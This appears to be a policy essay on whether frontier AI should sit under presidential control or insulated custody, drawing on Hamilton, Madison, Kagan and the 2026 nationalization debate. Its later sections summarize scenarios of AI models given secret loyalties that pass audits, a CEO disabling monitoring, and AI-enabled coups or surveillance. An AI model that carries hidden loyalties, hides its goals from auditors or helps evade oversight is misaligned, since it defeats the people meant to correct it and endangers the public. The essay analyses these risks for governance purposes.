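# Presidential control or insulated custody of national-security assets: the unitary executive and secured frontier AI

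## What does it mean to insulate a dangerous capability from the president?

Unitary executive theory holds that the U.S. Constitution gives all federal executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control the people who exercise it. Insulated custody conflicts with this view because it places a dangerous capability with people whom the president cannot freely command or replace. Americans have argued about the two since the country first built nuclear weapons. They now also argue about them for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day, because federal agencies test and use these models and because President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both spoken in favor of public stakes in the companies that build them.

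An old problem with dangerous capabilities is that guarding them gives the guards power. If the president commands the guards, a rash or ambitious president could misuse the capability. Otherwise, control rests with people whom voters did not elect and cannot dismiss. Insulation can shift this power to other people or split it among several, but it cannot eliminate it.

A custodian is the person or body that holds a capability and controls access to it. Insulation is any legal or technical arrangement that stops the president from directing or replacing the custodian at will. Examples include a statute that restricts the custodian's dismissal and a vault that opens only when officials of two different agencies turn their keys.

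### The constitutional text

Article II of the Constitution, which sets up the presidency, opens with the Vesting Clause, which places "the executive Power" in "a President". *The Executive Vesting Clause*, an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reads that power broadly. On its reading, the power traditionally covered carrying out the law, conducting foreign affairs, and appointing, directing and removing officers, though other clauses qualify it and give parts of it, such as declaring war, to Congress. The Take Care Clause, also in Article II, requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Heritage Foundation's *The Take Care Clause* interprets this to mean that the president may not violate federal law while executing it, or order subordinates to do so.

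Principal officers, such as the Secretary of Energy, answer directly to the president, who appoints them with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under another officer's supervision, and Congress may let a department head, a court or the president alone appoint them.

Impeachment is the only method of removing officials that the Constitution mentions. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026) explains how the Supreme Court inferred that the president can remove them too. The Court reasoned that one person cannot carry out all the laws, so the president needs subordinates. Because subordinates obey whoever can dismiss them, the president must have that power, or voters could not blame the president for what they do. This removal power competes with Congress's power to create offices, decide what they may do and set the qualifications for holding them.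 Since at least 1887, Congress has also given some officials for-cause protection, which lets the president remove them only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The alternative is removal at will, for any reason or none. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down for-cause protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes.

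Unitary executive theory comes in stronger and weaker versions, and scholars disagree on what the terms mean. In *The Unitary Executive*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2021) distinguish the versions by the president's power to remove officials. In a strongly unitary executive, the president has unrestricted power to remove the high-level officials who implement federal law. In a weakly unitary one, Congress may restrict removal as long as the president can still carry out the office's constitutional functions. They think both positions can claim support from the original understanding of the Constitution.

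*The Unitary Executive in the Age of American Authoritarianism* (Redish and Epstein, 2024) uses "strong" more broadly, for a theory that gives the president the power to direct and remove subordinates, plus inherent powers to protect the nation, meet emergencies and conduct foreign affairs without a statute. It defends a "limited" theory that keeps direction and removal but drops the inherent powers. As a warning, it cites a draft order from the weeks after the 2020 election, never issued, that would have relied on the Vesting Clause to have the Secretary of Defense seize voting machines.

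It is less confusing to use "strong" and "weak" only for the dispute about removal and to call inherent power "inherent power." The scope of the removal power determines whether a custodian can refuse the president and keep the job, while inherent power determines whether the president needs authorization from Congress before taking a model out of a private company's data center. A further question is whether a given power is preclusive, meaning that Congress cannot limit it by statute. Without preclusive power, a president might be entitled to act in an emergency while Congress is silent but have to stop once Congress forbids it.

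### Four powers

People who argue over who "controls" a weapon or a model are usually talking about four powers at once:

1. Holding it. This is custody, the physical or technical possession of the capability.
2. Setting the rules for access: who may enter the building, query the system or make a copy, and on what conditions.
3. Ordering its use. Use authority is the legal power to order that a capability be used, released or shared.
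4. Firing the holder.

Suppose Congress put the only copy of a powerful model in a vault at a national laboratory and barred everyone outside the laboratory from possessing it. The president has no copy and no password, but still controls how the model is used. The laboratory answers to the Secretary of Energy, who serves at the president's pleasure, and the statute leaves the rules for access to the executive branch. The president can sign an order admitting a military cyber unit and tell the secretary to have an operation run on the system. If the secretary refuses, the president can dismiss the secretary, and then the acting secretary, until somebody complies. The vault therefore offers much less protection than the word "custody" suggests, though each dismissal takes time and happens in public, and an official who refuses can warn Congress before leaving.

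The powers can be separated in other ways. Congress gave the early atomic stockpile to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission while the decision to use it stayed with the president. In June 2026 the government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, though it neither possessed the model nor could fire the people who did. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes from that episode that the contest is over authority and that ownership has become less important, which is close to the distinction above.

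### How a model differs from a warhead

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A company can serve millions of customers while keeping custody of the file, because customers send questions over the internet and receive only the model's answers. A secured frontier AI system is one of the most capable models, with its weights and access guarded against theft, often with government help.

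Much of the thinking about custody developed around nuclear weapons, and some of it applies poorly to AI model weights. A warhead is in one place, so an inventory will show if it is missing. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory cannot confirm that nobody else has them. Lawful transfers create the same problem. If a president orders a copy sent to a second agency, the first agency loses exclusive custody, and no later order can restore it with certainty because nobody can prove that the second agency kept no duplicate.

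The government built the atomic bomb, but private companies build frontier models, often in data centers that someone else owns, so custody begins outside the state and with more than one holder. The Cairo Review suggests that the large cloud providers may become regulators of a sort, because effective control over a model's release could depend as much on the company that hosts it as on the company that trained it.

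As Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, frontier models also lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, and open-source and Chinese competitors trail by only a few months. A custodian that has the model file but not the engineers and computers to build its successor therefore holds an asset that will soon lose its value.

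The largest difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI models is that the models have many more uses. A warhead can only be detonated or used as a threat. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at cyber operations, and gave it to selected companies and maintainers of critical software. According to reports in June 2026, the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A general-purpose model of that class can also sift intercepted messages, write political appeals to order, or process benefit claims. Firing a nuclear weapon is a single event that no one could overlook, so a rule requiring someone's consent beforehand is at least workable. Using a model involves a stream of small instructions, most of them lawful and routine, and the abuse may be a few lines among millions. A model would also be much more useful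 to a president than a nuclear weapon against a domestic opposition, because it can be used for surveillance and persuasion.

Some people reject the comparison to nuclear weapons altogether, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. He says that his processors are used in video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but wouldn't recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, and his point is weaker for a set of model weights that its own developer thought too dangerous to publish. The Cairo Review still takes his objection seriously, arguing that talk of weapons pushes governments toward weapons-style control whether or not the comparison is accurate.

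### Routes into government custody

A frontier system could come under government control by several routes, and most of them stop well short of custody.

The mildest option is security assistance, in which agencies help a company test and guard its models but the company keeps the weights. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make companies submit their models for vetting, and proposed voluntary testing instead. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 took this approach, inviting companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release.

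Contracts go further by bringing the model into government work on agreed terms. Anthropic put its Claude models into classified systems on two conditions: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon came to see those conditions as a supplier's veto over lawful military activity.

That quarrel escalated on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense; the extension then in force ran to September 2026. The Biden administration had already used it to make AI developers report on their training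 runs and safety tests. Whether it reaches further depends on the demand. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Congress designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that they fit a dispute over AI safety guardrails awkwardly. Requiring a company to give the Pentagon priority for an existing product is close to what Congress had in mind, but requiring it to retrain a model to remove safety guardrails is much further from that purpose.

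Part ownership gives the government votes in a company but does not by itself give anyone in government its model weights. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, including Intel. The legal footing is uncertain. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, found no clear basis for the Pentagon's stakes in either statute the department had cited.

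Full nationalization would bring the whole company into the government, including its weights, staff, and any computers it owns. It would also replace the private chief executive who holds the weights today, whom the president cannot fire, with a federal officer whom the president very likely could fire. Supporters of nationalization seldom discuss this change.

The Cairo Review expects Washington to avoid seizing AI companies for as long as it can and to practice "soft nationalization" instead, gradually tightening control over companies that stay in private hands. This starts with visibility, through reporting and testing. Conditional permission comes next, with government approval for certain deployments and a say over who may use risky capabilities. Operational integration follows, with classified development and secure facilities for selected models. Seizure becomes a serious option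 only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes, because it would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly. Those obstacles might not last long if officials became convinced that superintelligence was close, and the argument makes an exception for shocks of that size. The gradual path is awkward for insulation because it proceeds more by improvised responses to particular scares than by legislation. Influence over access and use therefore collects in the executive branch, while Congress never creates a custodian it could protect.

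### The ownership debate of 2026

Sanders's proposal is the most detailed. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax on every company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, paid in enough newly issued shares to give the government half the equity. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote those shares and fill as many board seats as they could win. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the commission as a way to block corporate decisions that hurt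 the public, and says Americans must be able to slow AI down. The bill would insulate ownership from the president, but it came eleven days before *Slaughter* put such removal limits in doubt. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law.

Trump's version has no commission and hardly any detail. He told reporters on June 5 that the government might take stakes in the leading AI companies and make the public a partner in them, which "would be a beautiful thing". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already been proposing a government stake in private, and by July he was suggesting 5 percent from each leading company, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

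Other proposals would have the government take over entire AI companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have it take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the stock market abandons them, which had not happened by December 2026. The research side would be run like the national laboratories and the data centers like public utilities, under closer oversight by Congress. They do not say who could dismiss the head of the new agency. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, sees no reason to wait for a collapse or to pay for the companies, because he believes they hold a weapon of mass destruction and are working their way into the security state.

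Opponents of nationalization are mostly advocates of free markets who worry about political control. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government that shares in the firms' profits will end up steering them, and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central management. A similar fear leads others to propose insulated custody, but these opponents would leave the models in private hands. Private ownership keeps the weights away from both the president and the voters.

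## Why might democratic accountability require presidential control?

The case for presidential control is much older than nuclear weapons or AI. It starts from the worry that when several people share a decision, the public may never learn which of them to hold responsible. By this reasoning, voters cannot hold the custodian of a dangerous capability accountable if that custodian is insulated from the president.

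### Hamilton and Madison on blame

Alexander Hamilton published the classic version of this argument in *The Federalist 70* in March 1788, during the campaign to ratify the Constitution. He defended a single president against people who wanted a council to share the executive power. He argued that such a council would hide mistakes. A governor who has made a bad decision can say that his council overruled him, and the council can say that it was too divided to do any better. Hamilton had seen this in New York, where the governor needed a council's agreement to appoint officials. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations.

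Hamilton thought the public lost two protections when several officials shared responsibility. Officials fear public opinion less when they share the blame, and voters find it harder to discover who misbehaved and remove them. Requiring the president to get a custodian's consent before using a weapon would divide responsibility much as the New York council did.

In *Federalist* 72, Hamilton applied the idea to subordinates. He wrote that the people who manage diplomacy, public money, the army and navy, and the operations of war are the president's "assistants or deputies" and should work under his supervision. He did not say there that the president alone must be able to dismiss them. In *Federalist* 77, he wrote that the Senate would have to agree to dismissals, and he adopted the opposite view only in 1789, as The Constitutionalist's *Upon More Mature Reflection* (2026) recounts.

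The First Congress debated whether the president alone could dismiss the secretary of foreign affairs. In *Remarks on the Removal Power*, Madison argued that the president is responsible to the country for what officers do only if they are responsible to him. He said that an officer whom the president could not dismiss would look for protectors in the Senate. Madison wanted a "chain of dependence" in which every officer depends on the president and the president depends on the community. George Clymer of Pennsylvania, whose speech is in Teaching American History's *A Debate on the President's Removal Power*, asked why citizens should be called together every four years to choose a president who would be "a mere cipher".

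Lawyers still disagree about what the First Congress settled, but the accountability argument is now part of constitutional law. The Supreme Court quoted both men in support of it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

### Kagan's version

Elena Kagan, then a law professor who had recently worked in the Clinton White House, gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Presidential Administration* (2001). The paper described how Bill Clinton took charge of domestic regulation by sending formal directives to agency heads and then announcing the results as his own.

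The legal claim in Kagan's article is mainly about how to read statutes, though readers can easily mistake the article for a defense of unitary executive theory. When Congress gives a decision to an executive official, such as a cabinet secretary, Kagan would usually read the statute as letting the president direct that decision. She did not extend this reading to the heads of independent agencies, and Congress could override it. She accepted that Congress has broad power to insulate officials from the president. In 2026, as a justice, she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. Her reasons therefore support presidential control as a good policy that Congress may reject.

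She gave two reasons why presidential control makes government more accountable. It makes government easier to see, because the president is one very visible person and agencies are opaque. It also connects agencies to an election. A president has a national constituency and needs its approval to get anything done, so he has reason to consider what the general public wants.

Kagan admitted that presidents respond to the public imperfectly, but she argued that the others who could steer an agency have a weaker connection to national opinion. They are the president's own appointees, permanent staff, leaders of interest groups, and members of congressional committees that seldom reflect the country as a whole.

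Her examples were rules on subjects such as tobacco and guns, and her comparison may have a different result for a secret weapon. *The Making of Presidential Administration* also criticizes her historical account as "Whig history", meaning a story of steady progress, and points out that for most of American history presidents drew their authority over agencies largely from statutes. This doesn't refute her comparison, but it suggests that American democracy functioned for a long time without presidential control of this kind.

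### The argument in steps

For a dangerous capability, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether to use the capability is a political choice, so somebody answerable to voters should make it.
2. Voters can punish a bad choice only if they can identify the person responsible and that person was in control.
3. An insulated custodian meets neither condition. Few voters know who the custodian is, and shared authority makes it unclear who controlled the outcome.
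4. The president can meet both conditions, so the president should control the custodian.

Whether to use an AI model to attack a foreign network or search citizens' records is a political choice, because it depends on how much risk and intrusion the country will accept, which technical skill cannot determine. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published by the developer OpenAI, supports the general point that representative government, and not companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI.

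Congress is also elected. If a statute forbids using a model for domestic surveillance, a custodian who refuses an order to use it that way is enforcing a choice that elected officials have already made. But Congress seldom decides everything in advance. As Kagan observed, it often leaves major questions open because it lacks knowledge, cannot agree, or wants someone else to take the blame. Whoever fills those gaps makes policy, and the gaps would be especially wide for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all its uses beforehand.

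If accountability requires that voters be able to identify a culprit, it matters whether they actually hold presidents responsible for what agencies do. Kagan wrote that the public holds presidents, and often presidents alone, responsible for much of the government's performance. That is plausible as a general observation about politics, but it does not establish that voters connect a particular agency's decision with the president, or that they blame him less when the law denies him control. A useful test would compare voters' reactions to similar failures at agencies the president commands and agencies he does not.

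The objection to insulation depends on whether voters consider who was in control when they assign blame. If they don't, they will punish the president for decisions he could not make, while the insulated custodian escapes blame. If they do, the president can use insulation as an excuse. Supporters of presidential control can object to either result, but they cannot assume both.

The claim that a custodian meets neither condition is too strong. If Congress named one director who alone could release a model, voters could easily find out who the director was and would know who controlled the release, but they could not dismiss the director. A committee that votes in secret is closer to Hamilton's council, because outsiders could not tell which members were responsible. The problem is better stated as a separation, present in both designs, between the person voters can dismiss and whoever controlled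 the outcome.

A custodian who must release the capability on any valid presidential order takes little responsibility away from the president, but one who can reject an order as unwise shares in the decision to use it. The accountability argument for presidential control is therefore much stronger for authority over use than for custody.

Congress could also require the custodian to record every order and every objection. Voters might then learn more about a president's conduct than if he had commanded alone, and he could not falsely claim that the custodian had overruled him. Hamilton anticipated something like this but doubted it would work, because people who share a decision can collude to obscure what each of them did, and few citizens will take the trouble to investigate. Automatic logs of an AI system's use would make collusion harder than it was in 1788, if someone outside the executive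 branch could read them.

### Speed and civilian control

In national security, there are other arguments for presidential control that do not depend on voters assigning blame. Hamilton believed that one person acts more decisively, secretly and quickly than a group, and that divided command is most dangerous in war.

Suppose foreign hackers have broken into the control systems of the power grid, and a federal agency wants a secured model to find and close the weakness within the hour. If a board has to meet and vote first, the country could lose electricity. But the government would rarely need to give a second agency a copy of a model, or connect a model to citizens' tax records, before a board could meet. Those decisions are closer to making law than to giving commands in a battle, and Hamilton himself thought that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, because disagreement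 there encourages deliberation. Speed is therefore a good reason to let the president act alone in a defined emergency, but a poor reason to let him do so every day.

Civilian control of the armed forces, a separate principle, requires people with weapons to obey elected civilians, so that generals do not decide when the country fights. Hamilton counted those who arrange the army and navy among the president's deputies. If the custodian of a major weapon can refuse the president, an unelected person shares in military command. If that person is an officer, the armed forces can overrule the government.

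Defenders of insulation have a partial answer. A statute that limits the president does not put soldiers in charge if the custodian is a civilian, and the members of Congress who pass it are elected civilians too. It also matters whether the custodian can act or only refuse, since someone who can only keep a warhead locked up cannot start a war with it.

A custodian's power to refuse is more dangerous with AI, however. If the government's networks depended on a model for their defense, a custodian who withheld it during an attack would be making a major military decision. And whoever runs a model day to day can usually give it instructions, so the people who guard it may also be able to use it without orders.

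### Custodians who serve themselves

The case for insulation rests on the assumption that custodians deserve more trust than the president. Madison doubted that officials would become neutral if the president could not dismiss them. He expected them to join with their friends in the Senate and reduce the president's power to "a mere vapor". The *Slaughter* majority similarly said that modern independent agencies often end up more subservient to Congress.

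Hamilton also feared that the members of a small council would conspire. The proposals of his day would have given the president a council of six to twelve. He warned that a clever leader could unite a group that small, and that the united group would have more influence than any one member. He also argued that people watch a single ruler more closely. His example was the decemvirs, ten Roman officials who usurped power together and whom he thought more dangerous than any one of them would have been. The same reasoning applies to a modern board with exclusive access to a powerful AI model.

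A custodian of AI might be able to take the capability for itself. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a scenario written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen at a private company. It begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional firm whose AI systems already do most of its research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses no request and keeps no logs, and he is using it to plan how to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him.

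To do this, the chief executive needs to switch off some monitoring and get into more of the company's computers. He tells a few compliant employees that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats, and they give him what he asks for. Copies of the model then retrain the company's systems on corrupted data. The president only later creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which reports to the president. The committee takes away the chief executive's special access, but the model it supervises is already loyal to him and passes that loyalty on to its successor. Rival companies audit the successor and find nothing. The chief executive ends up making the decisions, while the president is in charge in name only.

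The plot works only if developers can give AI systems the goals they intend while outsiders cannot reliably check those goals. One company must also be far ahead of its competitors, and its chief executive must want to rule. Kastner admits that the two technical assumptions are in tension, and he presents the scenario as one of a few that seem about equally likely. Members of the AI Futures Project guess that a chief executive has a 2 to 20 percent chance of becoming dictator through AI, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtly manipulating politics and social media could shift the balance of power enough for the plan to succeed.

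The scenario is a serious warning against entrusting a frontier model to a small group and protecting that group from dismissal, since laboratory insiders in government would have many of the same opportunities. It is weaker evidence for presidential control, because the committee in the story answers to the president and still fails. The power to fire people doesn't help once the system obeys somebody else. Kastner proposes early transparency, tamper-proof monitoring of employees, and a security system that no single person or AI fully understands. These measures would restrict everyone with access, whoever the boss is, and he notes that a head of state could attempt the same takeover.

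Even under for-cause protection, a president could remove a custodian caught planting secret loyalties, since that is malfeasance under any reading of the standard. But the president would need evidence, and the plot depends on keeping that evidence hidden. Removal at will lets a president act on suspicion, which is valuable if the suspicion is honest but dangerous if the president's real complaint is that the custodian refused an improper order.

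### Where elections fall short

The argument for control relies heavily on elections, which are an imprecise way to judge any single policy because a vote for president combines the economy, abortion, immigration and everything else. Someone who dislikes how the government uses its AI models may still prefer the incumbent to the alternative. Kagan conceded most of this, writing that election results rarely prove public support for even a candidate's main positions. She relied more on the time between elections, when a president who wants to stay popular has to keep considering public opinion.

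That reply works better for some abuses than for others. A nuclear strike would dominate any election that followed it. Steady misuse of an AI model for surveillance would have to compete with every other issue for voters' attention, even if they knew about it.

Elections are less able to hold second-term presidents accountable because the Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Hamilton argued against such a limit in *Federalist 72*. He wrote that a president who must leave has less reason to behave well, and that an ambitious one would be more tempted to try to prolong his power by force or trickery. The term limit is awkward for people who rely on Hamilton's account of accountability (*Federalist 68, 70, 72*), because he wanted presidents to depend on the people alone for staying in office and considered the hope of re-election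 part of what made accountability work.

Kagan replied that such presidents still care about their legacy, their chosen successor and their ability to pass legislation. These motives weaken toward the end of a term. Her own example of a president ignoring public opinion was Clinton's pardons on his last day in office. A custodian does not face voters, so the president may still be more accountable, but by less than the argument suggests.

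Impeachment is meant to hold presidents accountable between elections. Madison stressed that Congress can impeach a president at any time, and he thought presidential control of officers made impeachment more effective. If the president can dismiss officers, Congress can impeach him for failing to supervise them or for letting their crimes go unpunished. If the custodian were insulated, the president could argue in his defense that he had no power to stop it. But conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no president has been convicted. The threat of impeachment is weakest when the president's party is loyal to him.

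Congress can also hold hearings, cut budgets and change the law. Kagan's figures suggest that it uses its formal powers sparingly. Before 1983, nearly 300 statutes let one or both houses, or their committees, cancel agency decisions. Congress used those powers only 230 times, and 111 of those concerned deporting individual immigrants. Agencies may have given way before Congress had to act, so low use does not prove that Congress was weak. But Congress often learns of problems when citizens and interest groups complain to a committee, which political scientists call a fire alarm.

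Few outsiders can raise an alarm about a classified AI program, because few know it exists. Kagan thought that almost nothing a president does can stay hidden for long, but she was writing about regulation, where agencies publish their rules. She also warned that a president whose influence is hidden has more freedom to favor narrow interests. Hamilton praised both secrecy and public responsibility in the same essay, but the two conflict when a capability is secret.

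Briefing selected members of Congress would help, but they would depend on the custodian for information, and a custodian whom the president can fire at will has reason to withhold it. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) argues, in the context of regulation, that the law should preserve the ability of agencies' professional staff to resist the White House. A narrower protection would fit the accountability argument better. Congress could protect the custodian's right to report the president's orders without granting a right to refuse them. The president would keep command but be less able to hide how he used it.

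The most serious objection is that voters and Congress can punish a president only if they keep their power. If a president used a secured AI system to rig an election or silence the opposition, there might be no later vote to hold him responsible. In the 1789 debate, William Smith of South Carolina warned that his colleagues might be too dazzled by George Washington to think about his successors. Madison agreed that Washington's character should not decide the question, but expected voters to choose an unworthy president very rarely.

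In his essay, Hamilton wrote that it was wise for the king of Britain to have a council that answered for its advice, because nobody could hold the king himself to account. He argued that an American president needed no such council because the president was personally responsible for his conduct. By that reasoning, the case for leaving a capability under one person's command depends on the public's ability to remove that person after he has used it.

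## Why might a dangerous capability be safer outside one person's control?

Removal cannot remedy a president's misuse of a dangerous capability if the harm is permanent or if he has already made his removal impossible. Both are reasons to require someone else's cooperation before he can use it. Insulating the capability from presidential control might be useful even under an honest president, because it can make the government's promises believable and may keep policy closer to what most voters want.

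### Acts that cannot be undone

A check on a nuclear strike or the publication of model weights has to come beforehand to be useful, because nobody can reverse the strike or recover every copy of the weights. By contrast, an agency can withdraw a bad regulation, and the government can refund a tax it should not have collected.

AI could make more government acts irreversible by making them faster. Judges can normally halt an unlawful policy while a lawsuit proceeds. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) warns that AI systems could act too quickly for a court to intervene. Injured citizens would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government.

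*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a law professor's lecture on AI and presidential power, describes an extreme hypothetical case. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the East Coast's electrical grid. An American military AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and counterattacks under instructions officials approved in advance. Three minutes later, it has taken the foreign country's air defenses offline and destabilized its power grid. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president hears about it at breakfast.

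Nobody could have given or refused consent during those three minutes. Somebody had already made the decision by approving the instructions, so a requirement for a second person's consent would have to apply to that approval.

Requiring a custodian's consent can also block justified uses of the capability, because the custodian can be wrong too. Suppose the president and the custodian err independently. In crises where using the capability would be a mistake, the president would order it 1 time in 100 and the custodian would agree 1 time in 10, so requiring consent reduces wrongful uses to 1 in 1,000. But if each of them wrongly refuses 1 time in 20 when use is justified, the capability goes unused in almost 1 justified case in 10, about twice as often as if the president decided alone.

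Requiring a custodian's consent as well as the president's makes sense where a wrongful use would be much worse than a delay, as with publishing model weights, but not for repairing a power grid during an attack. A deadline, after which the request passes to a named alternate, would reduce the risk of deadlock. The benefit also depends on the custodian and the president making errors independently. A custodian who reads the same mistaken intelligence report as the president may make the same mistake, and one whom the president can dismiss has a reason to agree with him.

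### Replacing the people a coup needs

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep paying both. Any of these people can refuse or warn the intended victims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, letting a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed the paper in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

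The paper describes three ways this could happen. In the most direct, a political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Each replacement leaves one fewer person who could refuse an illegal order. The change might attract little notice, because a president could present it as a way to save money and the systems' obedience as ordinary civilian control. It would become visible only if somebody tested whether the systems refuse illegal orders.

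AI systems could also have secret loyalties, as in Kastner's scenario. A head of state who ran a government AI project, or could put enough pressure on a private developer, might obtain military robots that pass every security test but later carry out a coup for him.

The last route is exclusive access, in which only a few officials can use an AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use it to accumulate power gradually, until a coup was easy or unnecessary.

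Nobody has staged a coup in any of these ways. Replacing an army also requires machines that can hold a street or guard a prison, and armies still consist mostly of people. But surveillance, planning and payroll are largely computer work, so officials with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it against their opponents without robots.

With an insulated custodian, a usurper would again need one other person's cooperation. But a president can persuade, threaten or replace one official much more easily than thousands of soldiers. A custodian who controls the system alone might also attempt a takeover, as a company's chief executive might. The danger of coups is therefore a better argument for several custodians in separate institutions than for a single insulated one. Davidson and his coauthors recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties and buying AI for critical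 government functions from independent suppliers. They also recommend rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties, which would restrict both the president and the custodian.

### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

A president could also gain a great deal of power without a coup. Rozenshtein describes five ways this could happen and thinks current constitutional doctrine would allow most of them.

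Courts usually defer to presidents who declare emergencies, so the main limit on their emergency powers has been that emergencies were rare and eventually ended. That limit would disappear if hostile governments used AI to attack American infrastructure continually. In Rozenshtein's example, the crisis passes in 48 hours, but the government keeps the network surveillance and financial screening it set up in response.

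AI could also enable what he calls perfect enforcement. Prosecutors and agencies have never had enough staff to pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue. They would no longer need to choose if an AI system could identify every visitor who overstayed a visa and start a case against each. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offenses, so full enforcement would punish people more harshly than Congress intended.

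A third mechanism is information dominance. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and the practical limit on propaganda has been its cost. AI can write a different message for each citizen for almost nothing. Rozenshtein imagines a president who responds to a scandal with such messages, so that neighbors see contradictory accounts of it. The example assumes that the messages persuade people and that social media companies agree to make unfavorable news less prominent. Either assumption could be wrong.

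National-security secrecy hides AI systems whose reasoning even their designers can't fully explain. Rozenshtein calls this a "double black box," a term borrowed from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Members of Congress can't oversee systems they can't see or understand, and operations like the one at 3:47 a.m. end before Congress can try to oversee them.

The fifth mechanism matters most for unitary executive theory. Rozenshtein argues that AI could, for the first time, let a president fully control the executive branch in practice.

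### Control of three million employees

Lawyers have debated for two centuries whether the president may legally control everyone in the executive branch, but Rozenshtein argues that no president has been able to in practice. One person can't supervise some 400 agencies and nearly three million civilian employees, many of whom don't know what the president wants and some of whom quietly resist it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen."

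The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* gave presidents more legal power over the heads of agencies, but this practical obstacle remains. Rozenshtein thinks AI could overcome it in several steps:

1. The White House uses AI to read employees' emails, memos and chat messages. The law allows most of this, because federal employees have limited privacy in their work communications.
2. Engineers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Aides regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it where he disagrees.
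3. Officials have to clear their decisions with the model. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model can supply a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or a label for organic food.
4. AI systems take over routine decisions about individuals, such as claims for benefits or asylum. The White House can then make approval easier or harder everywhere at once.

His main evidence is that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by Trump, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Sorting replies is a much smaller task than running the government with AI. In Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the lecture, Rozenshtein said he did not know how far the team had gotten and called it largely a shambles.

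Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who interviewed Rozenshtein, doubted that a model could learn Trump's wishes reliably. His example was a second American strike on a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, which Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions, where close aides already try to guess what the president wants. He expected it to matter more in remote offices that no political appointee watches, where the model would only have to do better than the present chain of human subordinates.

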